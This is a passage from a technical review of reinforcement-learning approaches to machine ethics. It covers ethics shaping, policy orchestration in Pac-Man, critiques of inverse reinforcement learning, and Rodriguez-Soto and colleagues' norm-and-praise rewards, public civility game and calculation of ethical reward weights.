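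The penalty and the bonus also don't correspond to duty and praise. Suppose a robot is next to a quiet baby, people would run over it with probability 0.05, and the robot would currently do so with probability 0.9. The divergence is then about 2.4, so the penalty for running over the baby is $2.4c_n$ and the bonus for going around it is $2.4c_p$. The robot gets a bonus for not hurting a baby, which is only its duty. Very few people would throw themselves on a grenade as Urmson's soldier did, so ethics shaping would penalise an agent that favoured that act more than people do. Because the method measures how common an act is, it treats rare heroic acts the same way as rare terrible ones.

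### Constraints beside the task

Ethics shaping produces one combined reward and one policy. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018; final version 2019) instead trains two policies and lets a second learner choose between them. Its example is the video game Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase him. After he eats a special capsule, he can eat the ghosts for a while and score extra points. The researchers declared eating ghosts undesirable but did not give the agent this rule directly.

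The system has three parts:

1. Inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make it optimal, infers a reward from demonstrations in which Pac-Man avoids eating ghosts. Ordinary reinforcement learning on this reward yields the constrained policy.
2. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the points of the game yields the reward-seeking policy.
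3. An orchestrator looks at the state at each step and picks the policy that makes the next move.

The demonstrations again came from a program. The researchers trained a player with an extra penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost, and made it move at random 3% of the time to imitate human error. After 100 demonstrations, the system had inferred the following reward, here rescaled to the size of the game's own rewards:

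| Event | Points in the game | Inferred reward (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | 10 | 3 |
| Winning | 500 | 53 |
| Eating a ghost | 200 | −930 |
| Losing | −500 | −225 |

Under the constrained policy, the player ate only 0.03 ghosts per game on average. It scored 1,269 points, close to the maximum of 1,370 possible without eating any. Under the reward-seeking policy, it scored 1,676.

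To train the orchestrator, the researchers combined the two rewards with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\lambda\,(r_C+\gamma V_C)+(1-\lambda)\,(r_R+\gamma V_R)$$

Here $r_C$ is the inferred reward for the step just taken, $r_R$ is the number of points it earned in the game, and $V_C$ and $V_R$ are the corresponding values of the next state. Pac-Man ate many ghosts when $\lambda$ was 0.215 or less, and almost none when it was above 0.22. This is the same kind of threshold as in the corridor. Eating a ghost contributes $200(1-\lambda)$ from the game and $-930\lambda$ from the inferred reward, and these balance at about 0.18, which gives a rough estimate of the threshold. The values of later states presumably account for the gap between this estimate and the observed threshold.

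For moderate weights above the threshold, the orchestrator used the constrained policy whenever Pac-Man could eat a ghost and the reward-seeking policy otherwise. An observer can see which policy is in control at any moment, which Noothigattu and colleagues consider the main advantage of their approach. But they gave the orchestrator only one feature of the game, the distance to the nearest edible ghost, so they had already picked out the relevant information for it.

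*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) cautions against calling the constrained policy the ethical one. The inferred reward supports this caution. It describes how someone who doesn't eat ghosts plays Pac-Man, so it also includes points for dots and for winning, which are unrelated to the constraint.

Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2019), in *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*, applied a similar idea to single decisions, such as which film to recommend. A teacher first tells the agent which of its choices are allowed, and the agent then weighs what it has learned about the constraints against the reward it expects. With equal weights and 100,000 randomly chosen practice examples, the film recommender broke the constraints 212 times in 50,000 recommendations, compared with 27,654 times when it ignored them. The same weights worked far less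 well in a test with doses of the blood thinner warfarin, where the agent broke the constraints 4,151 times in 20,000 decisions, compared with 5,114 times when it ignored them. The agent earned its reward by prescribing the usual dose, so it lost reward every time it obeyed the rule not to prescribe the drug.

### What behaviour doesn't reveal

In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) responded to the suggestion that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, could give machines human values. They doubted that observing people's behaviour is enough to identify the norms those people follow.

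One problem with learning from human behavior is that people don't always behave well. In an example by Arnold and colleagues, an agent in a shop wants a trinket that is worth 60 to it and costs 30. It can buy the trinket or steal it, with a penalty of 100 if it gets caught. Ignoring a tiny penalty for time spent in the shop, buying is worth 30 and stealing is worth 60 minus 100 times the probability of getting caught, so stealing is worth more if that probability is below 30%. An agent that infers its reward from watching a successful thief will learn to steal. Wu and Lin partly address this by relying on many people with different goals, since most shoppers pay.

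Even good behaviour can be hard to interpret. Calling a nurse for somebody in pain and holding their hand are different acts, but both follow the norm of attending to people in pain. Different norms can also lead to the same behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), a Pac-Man who had to be "benevolent" behaved just like one who was forbidden to eat ghosts. It still matters which norm an agent has learned, because the two norms may require different acts in a new situation. An agent that has only learned what to do also can't explain why it did it, which makes mistakes harder to correct.

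Arnold and colleagues also raise a more technical objection to rewards in general. Their example has three states, which we can picture as two rooms joined by a corridor. After visiting room A, a robot must go through the corridor to room B, and after visiting room B, it must go back through the corridor to room A. The right choice in the corridor therefore depends on where the robot came from. If the state only records where the robot is now, no reward function can single out the right behaviour. As explained earlier, every such process has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. That policy makes the same choice in the corridor every time, so the robot keeps returning to the same room and breaks one of the norms on every trip after the first, and possibly on the first too. A reward of zero everywhere would make the correct policy optimal, but only because it makes every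 policy optimal.

The obvious solution is to include the last room in the state, just as the charging robot's state had to record whether it had charged. Arnold and colleagues accept this, but note that somebody then has to know which parts of the past matter morally, which can't be learned from behaviour alone. Recording the entire past would avoid the question, but the agent would never be in the same state twice and so could not learn from experience. Their objection therefore mainly shows that the designer has to know something about the norms first, rather than that rewards can't represent them.

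Wu and Lin claimed that ethics shaping can handle norms of this kind because it can update its model of human behaviour as new data comes in. Updating helps if the norms change, which is a different problem. In the corridor, people who follow the norms perfectly would go each way half the time, so the data would make either choice look fine.

Arnold and colleagues proposed to state norms explicitly in a logical language and let the agent maximise its reward only among the actions that best satisfy them. In their example, an agent on a nine-cell grid can reach either of two goals, and a norm forbids the one that is easier to reach, so the agent learns to go to the other. The system can still learn norms from observation by looking for rules, rather than a reward function, that fit the observed behaviour. In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, the same researchers, Kasenberg, Arnold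 and Scheutz, later tested this approach against inverse reinforcement learning and argued that it can work even if the observed agent is only maximising a reward.

Arnold and colleagues also noticed that some norms work like taboos, which people mainly have to avoid violating, while others are aspirations that people can fulfil to different degrees. Kindness to children, for instance, can mean helping a child who has fallen over or finding homes for hundreds of refugee families. They call the second supererogation. Their logical language has symbols for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden, but none for what is good beyond what is obligatory.

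### Several objectives, and what was still missing

The other influential criticism was about using a single reward. In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) argued that ethical, legal and safety-based proposals for constraining AI all require an agent to consider several factors that may conflict, and that maximising one expected utility is a poor way to do this. They recommended keeping a separate utility for each factor and choosing actions by a rule other than a weighted sum. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that an agent with a single reward depends heavily on that reward being accurate, and that designers often get it wrong.

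In Pac-Man, as in the corridor, the effect of a weight depends on the scale of the rewards. If the game doubled all its points and the inferred reward stayed the same, the threshold would move to about 0.36, and a Pac-Man with $\lambda$ at 0.3 would start eating ghosts again. Noothigattu and colleagues had matched the sizes of the two rewards, but the method was their own choice. A rule that compares policies on the constraint first, and considers points only to break ties, would avoid this problem, because doubling the points doesn't affect which policy does better on either measure.

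The ethical reward is separate from the task reward, but it still combines duties with praiseworthy acts. In Grab a Milk, avoiding quiet babies and soothing crying ones both contribute to the same total. Suppose the agent loses 10 points for running over a baby and gains 6 for soothing one. If it runs over one baby and soothes two, its ethical score is 2, while if it does neither, its score is 0. Most people would say that soothing two babies doesn't make up for running over a third. A designer could increase the penalty, but the penalty needed depends on how many babies there are to soothe and how much longer the harmless route is. To choose the right penalty, the designer would first have to say which policies count as ethical, and Wu and Lin don't.

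None of these proposals guaranteed that the agent would learn to behave ethically. Balakrishnan and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward their agent loses compared with the best policy, but not on how often it violates the constraints. Wu and Lin tried different weights and reported the best results. Their extra reward also changes as the agent's policy approaches the human one, so the standard guarantees for learning with a fixed reward don't apply. Noothigattu and colleagues found their threshold by training the orchestrator with different values of $\lambda$ and counting the ghosts that Pac-Man ate. They would have had to repeat this search for a different maze.

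## 2020: a moral value defined as norms plus an evaluation of acts

Wu and Lin rewarded an agent for ethical behaviour without saying which policies count as ethical. *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) defines a moral value, such as civility, as a set of norms and a function that scores how praiseworthy an act is. A policy is ethical only if it breaks none of the norms and earns as much praise as possible.

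### Norms before 2020

The norms came from earlier research on groups of software agents, which uses norms much as a town uses traffic rules. *On-line Automated Synthesis of Compact Normative Systems*, by Morales, López-Sánchez and colleagues, defines a norm as a precondition and an action that is obligatory, permitted or prohibited when the precondition holds. For example, a car at a junction is prohibited from going if there is a car to its left and nothing in front of it or to its right. A central authority watches the traffic for collisions and creates norms that would prevent them. These norms carry no sanctions, so a car that ignores one is worse off only if it crashes.

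*Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) introduced moral values to this research by considering how a regulator should choose among norms. At an airport, for instance, the regulator might let all passengers cross the border freely or require them to register their passports. The regulator knows which values each norm promotes and how society ranks those values, and prefers norms that support the higher-ranked ones. In this model, values influence behaviour only through the norms the regulator adopts, so it cannot encourage an act without making it a duty.

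### Defining a norm and a moral value

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues kept this kind of norm and added a penalty. A norm is now

$$n=\langle c,\ \theta(a),\ p\rangle$$

where

- $c$ is the condition under which the norm applies,
- $\theta$ is a deontic operator, which marks an action as obligatory, permitted or prohibited,
- $a$ is the action, and
- $p$ is a positive number, the penalty for not complying.

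In the paper's example, two agents are walking down a littered street. If an agent has litter in front of it and the other agent next to it, it is prohibited from throwing the litter at the other agent, and the penalty for doing so is 10.

A moral value $v$ is a pair

$$\langle N_v,\ E_v\rangle$$

in which $N_v$ is a finite set of norms that promote the value, and $E_v$ is an evaluation function. For a condition $c$ and an action $a$, $E_v(c,a)$ is positive if the action is praiseworthy, negative if it is blameworthy and zero if it is neutral. Civility, in the example, contains only the norm against throwing litter at the other agent. Its evaluation function is positive for putting litter in a wastebasket, negative for throwing it at the other agent and zero for everything else. This leaves out most of what people mean by civility, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call the pair the "signature"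 of a moral value to make clear that they don't intend to capture all of its richness.

The norms and the evaluations have to be consistent:

- if a norm prohibits $a$ under condition $c$, then $E_v(c,a)<0$, and
- if a norm permits or obliges $a$ under condition $c$, then $E_v(c,a)\ge 0$.

A designer therefore can't praise a forbidden act or blame an obligatory one. But an act can have a positive evaluation without being obligatory, which allows for supererogatory acts. For example, putting litter in the wastebasket is praiseworthy, but no norm requires it.

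The rule also allows an obligatory act to have a positive evaluation, so a designer could give a shopping robot a bonus for paying. This conflicts with the reasoning of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who explain that required acts, unlike recommended ones, don't deserve praise because duties are the minimum that everyone expects. To match that reasoning, the definition would have to set the evaluation of every obligatory act to zero.

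### Turning norms and praise into rewards

Norms refer to conditions, while a decision process has states. The translation therefore starts with a function $C(s)$ that lists the conditions that hold in state $s$, such as "litter in front" or "other agent adjacent". The penalty function for a norm $n=\langle c,\theta(x),p\rangle$ then checks whether taking action $a$ in state $s$ breaks it:

$$P_n(s,a)=\begin{cases}p & \text{if } c \text{ holds in } s,\ x \text{ is prohibited and } a=x\\ p & \text{if } c \text{ holds in } s,\ x \text{ is obligatory and } a\ne x\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

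The normative reward adds up the penalties for all the norms the agent breaks at that step, with a minus sign:

$$R_N(s,a)=-\sum_{n\in N_v}P_n(s,a)$$

The evaluative reward is the evaluation of the act, unless that is negative, in which case it is zero:

$$R_E(s,a)=\max\bigl(0,\ E_v(C(s),a)\bigr)$$

Finally, the agent receives $R_0+R_N+R_E$, where $R_0$ is the individual reward for its own task. In the street, each step that doesn't reach the goal costs an agent 1 point. With a penalty of 10 and a bonus of 10 for using the wastebasket, three ways of handling the litter earn the following rewards on the step in question:

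| Action | Individual reward | Normative reward | Evaluative reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the litter at the other agent | −1 | −10 | 0 | −11 |
| Push it aside without hitting anyone | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Push it into the wastebasket | −1 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

Throwing litter at the other agent has a negative evaluation as well as a penalty. Without the maximum in the formula, an agent would lose points twice for this act.

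The maximum also affects acts that are blameworthy but not forbidden, which Chisholm called offences. The next table shows what the agent receives in each of Chisholm's five categories, excluding the individual reward and anything it receives from the act it does instead.

| Kind of act | Norm | Evaluation $E$ | Doing it | Not doing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | Obligation | Zero or positive | $E$ | $-p$ |
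| Forbidden | Prohibition | Negative | $-p$ | 0 |
| Supererogatory | None | Positive | $E$ | 0 |
| Indifferent | None | Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Offence | None | Negative | 0 | 0 |

Offences, which are blameworthy but permitted acts, earn the same reward as indifferent acts, so an agent that learns from these rewards has no reason to avoid them. In 2022, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues explained that they give offences a reward of zero so as not to restrict the agent's choices further. This is reasonable if the designer wants to forbid only what the norms forbid, but the reward then omits the moral value's negative evaluation of these acts.

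Permissions don't affect the reward either, because an agent can't break them. In the 2020 definition they still matter for consistency, since an act that a norm explicitly permits can't have a negative evaluation. So an act can be an offence only if no norm mentions it. The 2022 version drops this restriction. It also limits evaluations to the range from −1 to 1 and sets every penalty to 1, so a designer can no longer make one breach worse than another by giving it a larger penalty. *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) still uses separate normative and evaluative rewards.

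### Which policies count as ethical

Because the three rewards are added, the value of a policy is also a sum, $V_0+V_N+V_E$. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define ethical behaviour using the last two terms. Holding the behaviour of any other agents fixed, they call a policy

- norm-compliant if $V_N=0$ from every state,
- praiseworthy if $V_E$ is as high as any policy could make it from every state, and
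- ethically aligned if it is both norm-compliant and praiseworthy.

Their later papers shorten "ethically aligned policy" to "ethical policy".

If a norm forbids running over babies, the robot that ran over one and soothed two can't be ethically aligned, however many it soothes. An agent that only does its duty isn't ethically aligned either if it could have earned praise. Because $V_E$ is a discounted sum, praiseworthy acts count for less the later they happen. If an agent could put the litter in the wastebasket on its third step but does so on its fourth, its policy is not praiseworthy in this sense, even though the street ends up just as clean.

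An ethically aligned policy doesn't always exist. If there is only one possible action and a norm prohibits it, every policy breaks the norm. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore consider only environments where ethical alignment is possible.

### The public civility game

The public civility game, invented to test the definition, is a Markov game, which extends a Markov decision process to several agents. Each agent has its own policy and reward, and the next state depends on all the agents' actions.

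Two agents, Left and Right, cross a small grid every day to reach their destinations, each three cells away. A piece of litter starts at random in one of six cells on their paths. At each step, an agent can move forward, left or right, or, if the litter is directly in front of it, push the litter in one of those directions. The litter can end up on the path, in a cell at the side or in a wastebasket. The state consists of the positions of the two agents and the litter, and a day lasts at most 20 steps.

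The task rewards and the discount factor are those of the corridor example, so an agent with a clear path has a value of 8.1. An agent also loses 3 points if the litter hits it. An agent that finds litter in its way might follow one of three policies:

- The unethical policy is to push the litter away at once, even if it hits the other agent.
- The regimented policy is to wait until the other agent is no longer nearby and then push the litter away.
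- The ethical policy is to push it all the way to the nearest wastebasket.

The regimented policy is norm-compliant but not praiseworthy. Under the definition, only the last policy is ethically aligned.

### Why the agents wouldn't choose civility

The table below gives the agents' expected values from the individual reward alone, averaged over the litter's starting positions. Each cell lists Left's value first. The table omits the regimented policy.

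| | Right is ethical | Right is unethical |
|---|---|---|
| Left is ethical | 5.30, 5.30 | 4.37, 6.38 |
| Left is unethical | 6.38, 4.37 | 5.45, 5.45 |

If Right is ethical, Left gets 6.38 by being unethical and 5.30 by being ethical. If Right is unethical, Left gets 5.45 by being unethical and 4.37 by being ethical. Being unethical is better by 1.08 in both cases, and the same holds for Right. Two agents that care only about their own tasks will therefore both be unethical. This pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing its policy alone.

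This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that in the dilemma both people do worse by pursuing their own interest than by cooperating. Here the agents get 5.45 each if both are unethical and only 5.30 each if both are ethical, so they wouldn't benefit from an agreement to be civil. Civility doesn't maximise their combined value either, because an agent that switches to the unethical policy gains 1.08 while the other loses 0.93. The case for civility has to come from the moral value itself, because neither agent's individual reward includes clean streets and the harm of being hit counts for only 3 points.

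Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call this a sequential moral dilemma, their term for any Markov game in which ethically aligned behaviour is possible but self-interested agents can settle on other behaviour. The conflict is between morality and self-interest, whereas a moral dilemma in philosophy is usually a conflict between moral requirements.

### Changing the rewards

Social scientists distinguish several ways out of a social dilemma. One can rely on people to care about each other, look for strategies that make cooperation worthwhile for selfish people, or change the rules, which is called a structural solution. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose a structural solution by adding the normative and evaluative rewards to each agent's reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* (Rodríguez Soto, 2023) gives a practical reason for this. The designer of an environment may not control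 how other people's agents learn or what goals they have, but can still set the rewards so that ethical behaviour is in the agents' interest.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues require the penalty and the bonus to be large enough that an ethical agent does better, even when the others' behaviour is worst for it, than an unethical agent does when their behaviour is best for it. In the payoff table, Left gets 4.37 in the worst ethical case and 6.38 in the best unethical case, so the new rewards must make up a difference of 2.01.

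They set both the penalty and the bonus to 10, and note that infinitely many other values would work. A rough calculation suggests that the bonus alone could be enough to make an agent use the wastebasket. By their estimate, each agent can use it on about half of all days. If the litter goes in on the third step, the bonus has a discounted value at the start of 0.49 × 10 = 4.9 on those days, or 2.45 averaged over all days. The bonus is also needed, because an agent that follows the regimented policy never incurs the penalty, so raising the penalty to 1,000 would give it no more reason to use the wastebasket.

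Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say their condition proves that any sequential moral dilemma can be solved by choosing suitable values. This seems too strong, because the condition compares an ethical agent in one situation with an unethical agent in another, where the other agents may behave differently. Suppose either agent could reach the same piece of litter. If Right always gets there first, Left earns no praise, however large the bonus. If Right leaves the litter alone, Left can bin it later than necessary and still earn most of the bonus, even though this policy is not ethically aligned. Raising the bonus would then favour the policy that should score lower. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also prove that a weaker condition is sufficient, and it avoids this problem by comparing the two policies when the other agents behave the same way.

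Checking the condition can also take a lot of computation in larger games. Rodríguez Soto describes the rewards of the 2020 game as hand-crafted, and the group's next step was to calculate how heavily to weight the ethical reward.

### What the penalty achieved and what the praise added

The experiment compared three scenarios. In the unethical scenario, the agents received only their individual rewards. In the regimented scenario, they could also incur the penalty, and in the ethical scenario, they could earn the bonus as well. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues liken the unethical scenario to the state of nature in political philosophy, and the regimented one to a society that has absorbed only the minimum that civility requires.

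Both agents trained with Q-learning for 3,000 days, and the researchers then observed them for another 1,000. They repeated this 300 times for each scenario, with the following average results:

| Scenario | Steps per trip | Share of days with an agent hurt | Litter left at the side | Litter in the wastebasket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: no ethical reward | 3.68 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Regimented: penalty only | 4.05 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
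| Ethical: penalty and praise | 4.08 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The penalty alone eliminated the violence. It also made the street cleaner, although the norm doesn't cover cleanliness. Without the penalty, the litter was still on the path at the end of 74% of days, because the agents usually pushed it along instead of off to the side. With the penalty, this happened on only 10% of days. On the other days, the litter ended up at the side or in the wastebasket equally often, as one would expect if both were about equally convenient and the agents had no other reason to prefer one.

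Adding the bonus gave the agents a reason to use the wastebasket, and they put all the litter in it. Duty and praise therefore had different effects, and measuring only violence would have shown no difference between the regimented and the ethical scenario. This comparison is more informative than most in the field, since Vishwanath and colleagues found that researchers generally compare their ethical agents with agents that have no ethics. They also note that all the papers using the public civility game come from one team.

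The praiseworthy act added little to the length of a trip, however. A trip took 3.68 steps in the unethical scenario and 4.08 in the ethical one, a difference of 0.40. The penalty accounts for 0.37 of this and the bonus for only 0.03, which is less than the reported margin of 0.1. Nearly all of the agents' sacrifice therefore went into not hurting each other, although Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe them as sacrificing part of their individual goal to keep the street clean. The bonus mostly settled a choice between two places to put the litter. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to do a small favour, but it is less informative about acts beyond duty that require a large sacrifice, such as those that led Urmson to his argument.

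There was also no scenario with the bonus but no penalty. Each day has only one piece of litter, so an agent that takes it to the wastebasket can hardly also throw it at someone. A large enough bonus might therefore have prevented the violence on its own. Testing whether both rewards are necessary would require an environment in which an agent can hurt someone and still earn praise.

How much individual reward agents appear to lose by being civil also depends on the discount factor. Without discounting, an agent's individual reward is roughly 20 points minus 1 for each step and 3 for each time the litter hits it. That comes to about 15.9 per day in the ethical scenario and, if one agent is hit on 63% of days, an average of about 15.4 in the unethical scenario. Two civil agents would then do slightly better at their own tasks than two uncivil ones, the reverse of the payoff table. With discounting,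 arriving one step later in the corridor reduces an agent's value from 8.1 to 4.67, so even a short delay reduces value more than the injuries it prevents would.

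## 2021 to 2022: the ethical decision process and its guarantee

In 2020, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the penalty and the bonus to 10 by hand and then looked at what their agents learned. Over the next two years, they worked out how to calculate a weight for the ethical reward that is certain to be large enough. They presented the calculation in a workshop paper in 2021. Later that year, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar published a revised version in the conference paper *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*. In a 2022 journal article, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues combined the calculation with the definition of a moral value.

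All three papers divide the designer's work into two steps. Reward specification turns ethical knowledge, such as the norms and evaluations that make up civility, into an ethical reward. Ethical embedding then adds this reward to the agent's task reward, with a weight that makes ethical behaviour the agent's best option. Vamplew and colleagues had objected that behaviour under a weighted sum depends heavily on the relative scale of the rewards. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues accept this objection but keep the weighted sum, because an agent can then learn with an ordinary method such as Q-learning. To address the objection, they calculate the weight separately for each environment.

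### The model and its two kinds of policy

An ethical multi-objective Markov decision process, or ethical MOMDP, is an MOMDP

$$\mathcal{M}=\langle S,\ A,\ (R_0,\ R_N+R_E),\ T\rangle$$

where $R_0$, $R_N$ and $R_E$ are the individual, normative and evaluative rewards, as in 2020. The agent thus has two objectives, its task and ethics, and the ethical objective has two parts. In the conference paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues list the three rewards separately and give each its own weight. In both versions a policy has three values, $V_0$, $V_N$ and $V_E$.

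A policy $\pi$ is ethical, according to the 2021 papers, if

$$V_N^{\pi}=\max_{\pi'}V_N^{\pi'}\qquad\text{and}\qquad V_E^{\pi}=\max_{\pi'}V_E^{\pi'}.$$

No possible policy incurs less in penalties or earns more praise than an ethical policy. An ethical policy must therefore earn at least as much praise as the agent could have earned by breaking norms.

An ethical policy is ethical-optimal if it also has the highest individual value among the ethical policies:

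$$V_0^{\pi}=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_e}V_0^{\pi'}$$

where $\Pi_e$ is the set of ethical policies. In the litter game, an ethical-optimal agent puts the litter in a wastebasket as early as it can and otherwise heads for its goal as fast as possible. There may be several ethical-optimal policies, but they all have the same three values.

This definition puts ethics strictly before the task. If a policy earns slightly less praise than it could, no amount of individual reward makes it ethical. Urmson thought that the soldier who doesn't jump on the grenade does nothing wrong, but if jumping is praiseworthy and possible, the definition doesn't count a policy of staying put as ethical. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues admit in a footnote that the definition may seem too restrictive, and ask readers to treat it as a requirement for proving guarantees, like the assumption in game theory that rational players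 always maximise their utility. That is a fair reason to use the definition in a theorem, but it doesn't show that an agent which only does its duty behaves unethically.

### The smallest possible penalty, or none

The 2022 paper has a different condition for norms. Instead of the highest attainable normative value, it requires

$$V_N^{\pi}=0,$$

as the 2020 paper did. A value of zero means that the agent breaks no norm on any path that can occur. The normative reward is never positive, so nothing the agent does later can cancel a penalty. If the agent has a probability $q$ of incurring a penalty $p$ at step $t$, then

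$$V_N^{\pi}\le -q\,\gamma^{\,t-1}p<0.$$

For example, at a discount factor of 0.7, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a 10-point penalty at the twentieth step lowers the normative value by only about 0.00001. That is enough to make the policy unethical, because the value is no longer zero. The sum of the two ethical rewards, however, can be zero even when the agent breaches a norm. An agent that loses 10 points for a breach and gains 10 for a good deed at the same step has the same total as an agent that did neither.

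If at least one policy breaks no norm, the highest attainable normative value is zero and the two definitions agree. They differ only when every policy has some chance of breaking a norm. Suppose a delivery robot's brakes fail on a ramp, and it can only steer into one parked bicycle or two. A norm prohibits hitting bicycles, with a penalty of 10 for each. Hitting one bicycle is ethical under the 2021 definition, provided that no other policy would earn more praise, but under the 2022 definition the robot has no ethical policy.

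The 2022 definition is closer to the ordinary meaning of keeping a norm, but the 2021 definition still gives the robot a goal when it can't avoid every breach. That goal is the smallest total penalty, which doesn't always mean the fewest breaches, because later penalties are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.7, one breach at the first step carries a penalty of 10, while two breaches at the fifth and sixth steps carry a total penalty of only 2.4 + 1.7 = 4.1. If these were the only options, the robot would have to break the norm twice to satisfy the 2021 definition. Discounting can't cause this problem under the 2022 definition, which requires a penalty of zero, because discounting doesn't change zero.

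### When it is safe to add duty and praise

The guarantee depends on the existence condition, the assumption that the environment allows at least one ethical policy. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues made this assumption in 2020 and now connect it with the philosophical principle that "ought" implies "can".

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that, under this condition, any policy that maximises $V_N+V_E$ is ethical. Let $N$ be the highest attainable normative value and $E$ the highest attainable evaluative value.

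1. No policy can have a sum above $N+E$, because neither part can exceed its own maximum.
2. An ethical policy has exactly this sum. Since at least one exists, $N+E$ is the highest attainable sum.
3. If a policy reaches $N+E$, its normative value must be $N$ and its evaluative value $E$. A shortfall in one would have to be offset by an excess in the other, which is impossible.

The Grab a Milk robot that ran over one baby and soothed two had a higher ethical score than one that did neither. But if the existence condition holds, the robot can soothe both babies just as early without running over anyone. With the bonus of 6 for each baby, and ignoring discounting, it scores 12 instead of 2. Breaking the norm has no advantage because the robot can earn the same praise without doing so.

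According to both 2021 papers, dividing the ethical reward in two prevents an agent from accumulating praise while disregarding norms. The proof suggests that this protection comes instead from the condition that an ethical policy exists. An agent that maximises the sum of the two rewards can't tell a small penalty from a missed bonus, but if the condition holds, it doesn't need to, because the policies with the highest sum are exactly the ethical ones. The division matters earlier, when the designer defines what counts as ethical and checks whether the condition holds.

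The condition also makes the relative weight of penalties and praise less important. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues justify adding the two rewards on the ground that duty and praise are equally important, but the proof doesn't depend on this. It also works for $aV_N+bV_E$, where $a$ and $b$ are any positive numbers, so a designer could multiply every bonus by 100 without changing which policies maximise the ethical reward. The sizes of the penalties and bonuses do matter once the individual reward is included.

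### A large enough weight

After the embedding, the agent receives one reward at each step:

$$R_0+w_e\,(R_N+R_E)$$

The individual reward has a weight of 1, and $w_e$ is the ethical weight. The ethical embedding problem is to find a positive $w_e$ for which every policy that is optimal under the combined reward is ethical-optimal. The condition covers every optimal policy because, if an unethical policy tied with an ethical-optimal one, the agent might learn the unethical one.

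The main theorem is that a solution exists whenever the existence condition holds and the numbers of states and actions are finite. To see why, compare an ethical-optimal policy, whose values are marked with an asterisk, with an unethical policy $\rho$. The ethical-optimal policy has the higher total if

$$w_e>\frac{V_0^{\rho}-V_0^{*}}{(V_N^{*}+V_E^{*})-(V_N^{\rho}+V_E^{\rho})}.$$

The numerator is what the agent would gain on its own task by choosing $\rho$, and the denominator is the ethical value it would lose. The denominator is positive because, by the previous theorem, an unethical policy can't have the highest ethical sum. So every unethical policy has a finite threshold above which it can't be optimal.

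There are finitely many deterministic policies, so one of these thresholds is the highest. Any weight above it rules out every unethical deterministic policy. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy, so with such a weight that policy must be ethical. All ethical policies have the same ethical value, so the optimal one has the highest individual value among them, which makes it ethical-optimal. If the agent may start in several states, the weight has to be high enough for each of them.

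Policies that involve chance don't require a higher weight. Suppose an agent tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to follow the unethical policy or the ethical-optimal one. Its gain on the task and its ethical loss are both half as large as under the unethical policy, so the threshold stays the same.

In 2022, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues gave a slightly different proof. They weight the individual reward by $1-w$ and the ethical reward by $w$, and consider an unethical policy that earns more individual reward than the ethical-optimal one. The unethical policy has the higher weighted total at $w=0$ and the lower one at $w=1$. The difference between the two totals is linear in $w$, so they tie at exactly one weight, and the ethical-optimal policy has the higher total at every weight above it.

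The theorem sets no upper limit on the ethical weight, which may need to be very large if the praise comes late. Suppose an agent could either reach its goal on the fifth action or make a long detour, putting the litter in a wastebasket on the fifteenth action and reaching the goal on the sixteenth. With the rewards of the litter game, the detour reduces its individual value by about 5.5. The bonus of 10 has a discounted value of only 0.07 at the start, so the agent would choose the detour only if the ethical weight exceeded 81.

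### The litter game with one learner

To illustrate the method, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues changed the public civility game so that only the left agent learns. The litter always starts directly in front of it. In the workshop paper and the 2022 paper, the right agent moves forward on every turn except the first, when it stays where it is half the time. The rewards for reaching the goal (20) and for every other step (−1) are the same as before, as is the discount factor of 0.7. The penalty and bonus of 10 are also unchanged in the 2021 papers.

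Because the litter is in the way, the agent needs at least four actions to reach its goal. Its individual value depends only on when it arrives:

| Goal reached on | Calculation | Individual value |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth action | −1 − 0.7 − 0.49 + 0.343 × 20 | 4.67 |
| Fifth action | −1 − 0.7 − 0.49 − 0.343 + 0.240 × 20 | 2.27 |
| Sixth action | −1 − 0.7 − 0.49 − 0.343 − 0.240 + 0.168 × 20 | 0.59 |

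Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues find that only three policies are ever optimal as the ethical weight increases from zero:

| Policy | Individual value | Normative value | Evaluative value | Ethical weights for which it is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −5 | 0 | 0 to 0.52 |
| Regimented | 1.43 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.52 to 0.70 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.70 and above |

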